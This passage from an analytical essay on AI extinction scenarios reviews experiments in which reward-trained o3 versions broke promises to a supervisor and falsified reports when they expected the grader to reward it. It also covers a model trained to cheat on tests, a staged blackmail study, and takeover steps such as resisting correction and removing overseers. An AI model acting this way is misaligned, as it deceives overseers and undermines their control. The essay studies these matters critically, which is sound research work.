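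An early trial showed that the authorities' preferences had to conflict for the team to tell whom a model was trying to please. The documents in that trial gave only one authority's wishes. A model that the team had trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that European law required a certain style, inferred that the leaders must want people to obey the law, and adopted the style.

The researchers applied the method to four versions of o3, saved at different points in a training run without safety training. They began with harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average over 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions followed the grader more. The results changed comparatively little when the documents put users in conflict with OpenAI's leaders, or either group in conflict with European law.

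The team then tested honesty by making a model promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, which it needed to finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

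The late version was more honest than the early one when it predicted that honesty would be advantageous, and much less honest when it predicted that it wouldn't be. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar pattern.

The team also examined a version of gpt-oss-120b that another group's training had taught to cheat on programming tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in the one that cheated. In a second pair of models, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

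This is good evidence that training by reward can make a model's honesty depend on what it thinks is being rewarded. It comes from one training run, mostly short programming tasks, and models without the safety training that companies normally add. Negative results are also hard to interpret. If two copies behave alike, the model's behavior may not depend on what it thinks about the grader, or the documents may not have convinced it.

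The biggest gap for the electricity story is that the method can't show why a model follows the grader. The model may be pursuing reward for its own sake, or it may be satisfying the grader to protect some other goal. Only a lasting goal would give it a reason to remove the officials who check its reports. The experiment makes the first lie in the story more believable, but gives little support to anything that happens after the ministry loses control.

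### Whether the tests are only theatre

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare this kind of research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Many researchers were impressed when a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. After Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, funding for the field collapsed.

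Summerfield and colleagues find similar problems in the AI tests. According to the blackmail study's own supplementary material, its scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. A model that takes the only option left may just be finishing the story it was given. Summerfield and colleagues compare models to a good actor, who can play a gangster without wanting to hurt anybody.

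They also suggest that menacing plots make ordinary confusion look sinister. A model told both to finish its work at all costs and to shut down will sometimes do one and sometimes the other. Nobody would see a threat to humanity in a model that wavered the same way after being told to recommend one dessert and also told that another was better.

A staged test can still show that a model is able to do something, even if it doesn't show how often the model would do it unprompted. The comparison with an actor also fails once a model has real tools instead of props. If a model playing a ruthless assistant has access to a real email account, the threats it sends are real, and whether the model "meant" them makes no difference to the people who receive them.

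The comparison is a stronger objection to scenarios with long plots. A character in a play stops scheming when the play ends, but Sable pursues the same aims for three years, through many copies and in very different situations. No short test can show that a model would do that.

Højmark and colleagues used proper controls. Their two copies of a model faced the same task with the same wording, yet one broke its promise 87% of the time and the other 9%, so a menacing plot can't explain the difference. They also trained three models, each to please a known authority, and checked whether their method could identify that authority. It usually could, although the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

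Models may also recognise that they are being tested. When Højmark and colleagues described the conflict in the instructions, some models sided with the user because they thought the graders would reward it. Good behaviour in such a test is therefore poor evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, and bad behaviour may also be misleading if the model is playing along with an obvious plot. Training the beliefs into the model makes the test harder to spot, but Højmark and colleagues warn that more capable models may notice that someone has tampered with their beliefs.

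### How dated predictions fared

Scenarios with dates can also be checked against later events. Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, from 2021, has a good reputation. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander says that anyone who missed the publication date might take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history. But Alexander was working with Kokotajlo by then, and his remark is an overall impression, not a count of correct and incorrect predictions. Kokotajlo expected events to depart from his story quickly. He asked critics to judge him against equally detailed stories that they had written in 2021. That is a fair request, but few people had written one.

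In February 2026 the AI Futures Project published a more exact check on its own scenario, *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* expresses each result as a speed, with 100% meaning that events kept pace with the scenario. The overall figure was 58–66%. At 65%, events that take a year in the scenario take about 18 months in reality. Progress was surprisingly slow on a test of fixing software faults, where the project had predicted a score of 85% by the middle of 2025.

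The figure depends on the averaging method. The forecasters grouped their predictions into categories before averaging them. Counting every prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The forecasters deserve credit for choosing the less flattering method, but outsiders should still repeat the exercise.

Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that by October 2026, events had moved 70–90% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario. Revenue had risen faster than in the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic's rate that month was about $65 billion.

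Benjamin Todd also scored other forecasters over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting political events, were among those who underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

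The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an important unsolved problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%.

Other evidence suggests that "almost everyone" is too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored survey forecasts for the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard maths problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best AI scored 40.7%. Forecasters were fairly close on two other tests and about right on a third. They were badly wrong only on a cybersecurity test, where they expected 62% and AI reached 82%. Todd, by contrast, had expected 32% on FrontierMath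 by the end of 2026, and AI had reached 94% by September. Forecasters as a group predicted 2025 better than 2026.

### What accurate predictions say about the ending

These results weaken the case of anyone whose main objection to extinction stories is that AI won't improve so quickly. They are much weaker evidence about the ending, because many people who reject it expected the same improvements. In *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, a comment on the scenario, a reader who could be called a hardcore sceptic disagreed significantly with its technical predictions only from the start of 2027. A correct prediction about 2026 therefore can't show whether the scenario or this reader is right about 2028.

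Bayes' rule makes this exact. It multiplies the odds on a claim by the ratio

P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose a reader gives a scenario's ending a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that fast progress up to 2026 was 80% likely if the ending is coming and 70% likely if it isn't. Seeing that progress multiplies the odds by 8/7, which raises the 10% to about 11%. An event five times as likely if the ending is coming as if it isn't would raise the 10% to about 36%. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning explains why a long list of correctly predicted benchmark scores may hardly change a sensible reader's estimate of the ending.

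Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, separates two predictions that people often treat as one: that AI would improve very fast and that it would transform the world. He thinks events have clearly supported the first, but he sees little sign of the second in economic growth or employment. Todd agrees that the effects on both have been small so far, and adds that most forecasters expected this. Since believers and sceptics both predicted the lack of disruption, it is weak evidence for either view.

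The predictions about people may be the weakest part of these scenarios. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that almost all forecasts by people who predict doom have been wrong. That claim is hard to reconcile with Todd's scores if it is about AI's abilities. Mock makes a better, more specific point that these forecasters assume politicians respond sensibly to arguments, and leave out bad faith, impulse and personal rivalry. The *AI 2027* team could only guess at the future of American politics, and an extinction story depends on political decisions at least as much as on benchmark scores.

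Events are more informative when believers and sceptics expect them to turn out differently. The ending would gain support if a system outside any test secretly copied itself and gathered resources, if corrections kept wearing off as models became more capable, or if models that had been through full safety training followed their graders more with each generation.

On the other side, the gap that Højmark and colleagues measured might shrink in stronger models, even on tasks that last for weeks. Research might stop speeding up even with AI doing most of it. Or governments might agree on a limit and catch the first company to break it. None of these would settle the question, but any of them should be stronger evidence than another record score in mathematics.

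### Whether anyone could refute the story

An extinction forecast with a date can be proved wrong, although critics often say that no extinction scenario can be. Anyone alive on 1 January 2036 can refute the forecast that everyone will be dead by the end of 2035, but if it came true, nobody would be left to confirm it.

The complaint is fairer when a scenario has no date. "AI could kill everyone" remains possible however long people survive, and a critic can refute it only by showing that some necessary step is impossible. Claims of the form "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" cannot be refuted until somebody builds it. An author who does give a date can keep moving it. AI Futures Project has changed its central dates several times, but it published its reasons and moved the dates both earlier and later, which is what forecasters should do when evidence arrives.

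An author can make it harder to cheat by saying in advance what would count as failure. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* does this for *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. By mid-2026, the scorecard rated three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that freely available models would fade), two as open and two as too early to grade. It also names the evidence that would reverse each verdict.

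Better evidence might narrow the debate, since people seem to disagree more about causes and forecasts than about values. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. They paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the premises at the root of each pair's disagreement. About 40% of these basic disagreements concerned causes and effects, and 26% concerned forecasts. Only 19% concerned present facts, although facts made up 39% of the premises. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, but the result fits the fact that sceptics and believers can draw opposite conclusions from the same benchmark scores.

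Koçak and colleagues expect evidence to narrow disagreements about forecasts and research to narrow disagreements about causes, but this is too hopeful for some disagreements about causes. In one of their examples, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy disagree about, among other things, whether a large number of well-behaved AIs could make a catastrophic failure recoverable. Small failures can give some evidence, but only a catastrophic one would test this fully.

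The premises of a typical story, including the sixth step that Swoboda and colleagues leave out, therefore have very different standing.

| Premise | Standing | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Training can produce a goal that nobody intended | Tested, and true of some systems | A reliable way to check what a model has learned |
| Systems seek resources and try to stay in operation | Testable, but most evidence comes from staged cases | Models that don't do this in long, ordinary jobs |
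| AI improves AI until it far exceeds people | Testable as it happens | A speed-up that stalls |
| Systems resist correction | Testable on systems too weak to succeed | Corrections that last when a model thinks nobody is checking |
| A superintelligence defeats every attempt to regain control | Untestable before the event | Indirect evidence only, such as weaker overseers who reliably control stronger systems |
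| Everyone dies | Untestable before the event, apart from the physics and biology | A shelter that keeps people alive for generations without outside help |

An author should be able to place every premise of a scenario in such a table, and should be suspicious if all the important ones fall in the last two rows. The paperclip maximizer refutes a principle and makes no prediction, so it doesn't need the table. The electricity story does need it, and its weakest premise, that no machine builds a shelter for the last islanders, belongs in the bottom row.

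The fourth row is the difficulty Kovarik and colleagues began with. Testing a weak system is safe, but the result may not carry over to a strong one. Researchers learn more from testing a stronger system, but the test is also more dangerous if the premise is true. They can reduce the danger by testing at every small increase in ability and deciding beforehand which result would make them stop. This works only if abilities grow gradually enough to allow a test between steps.
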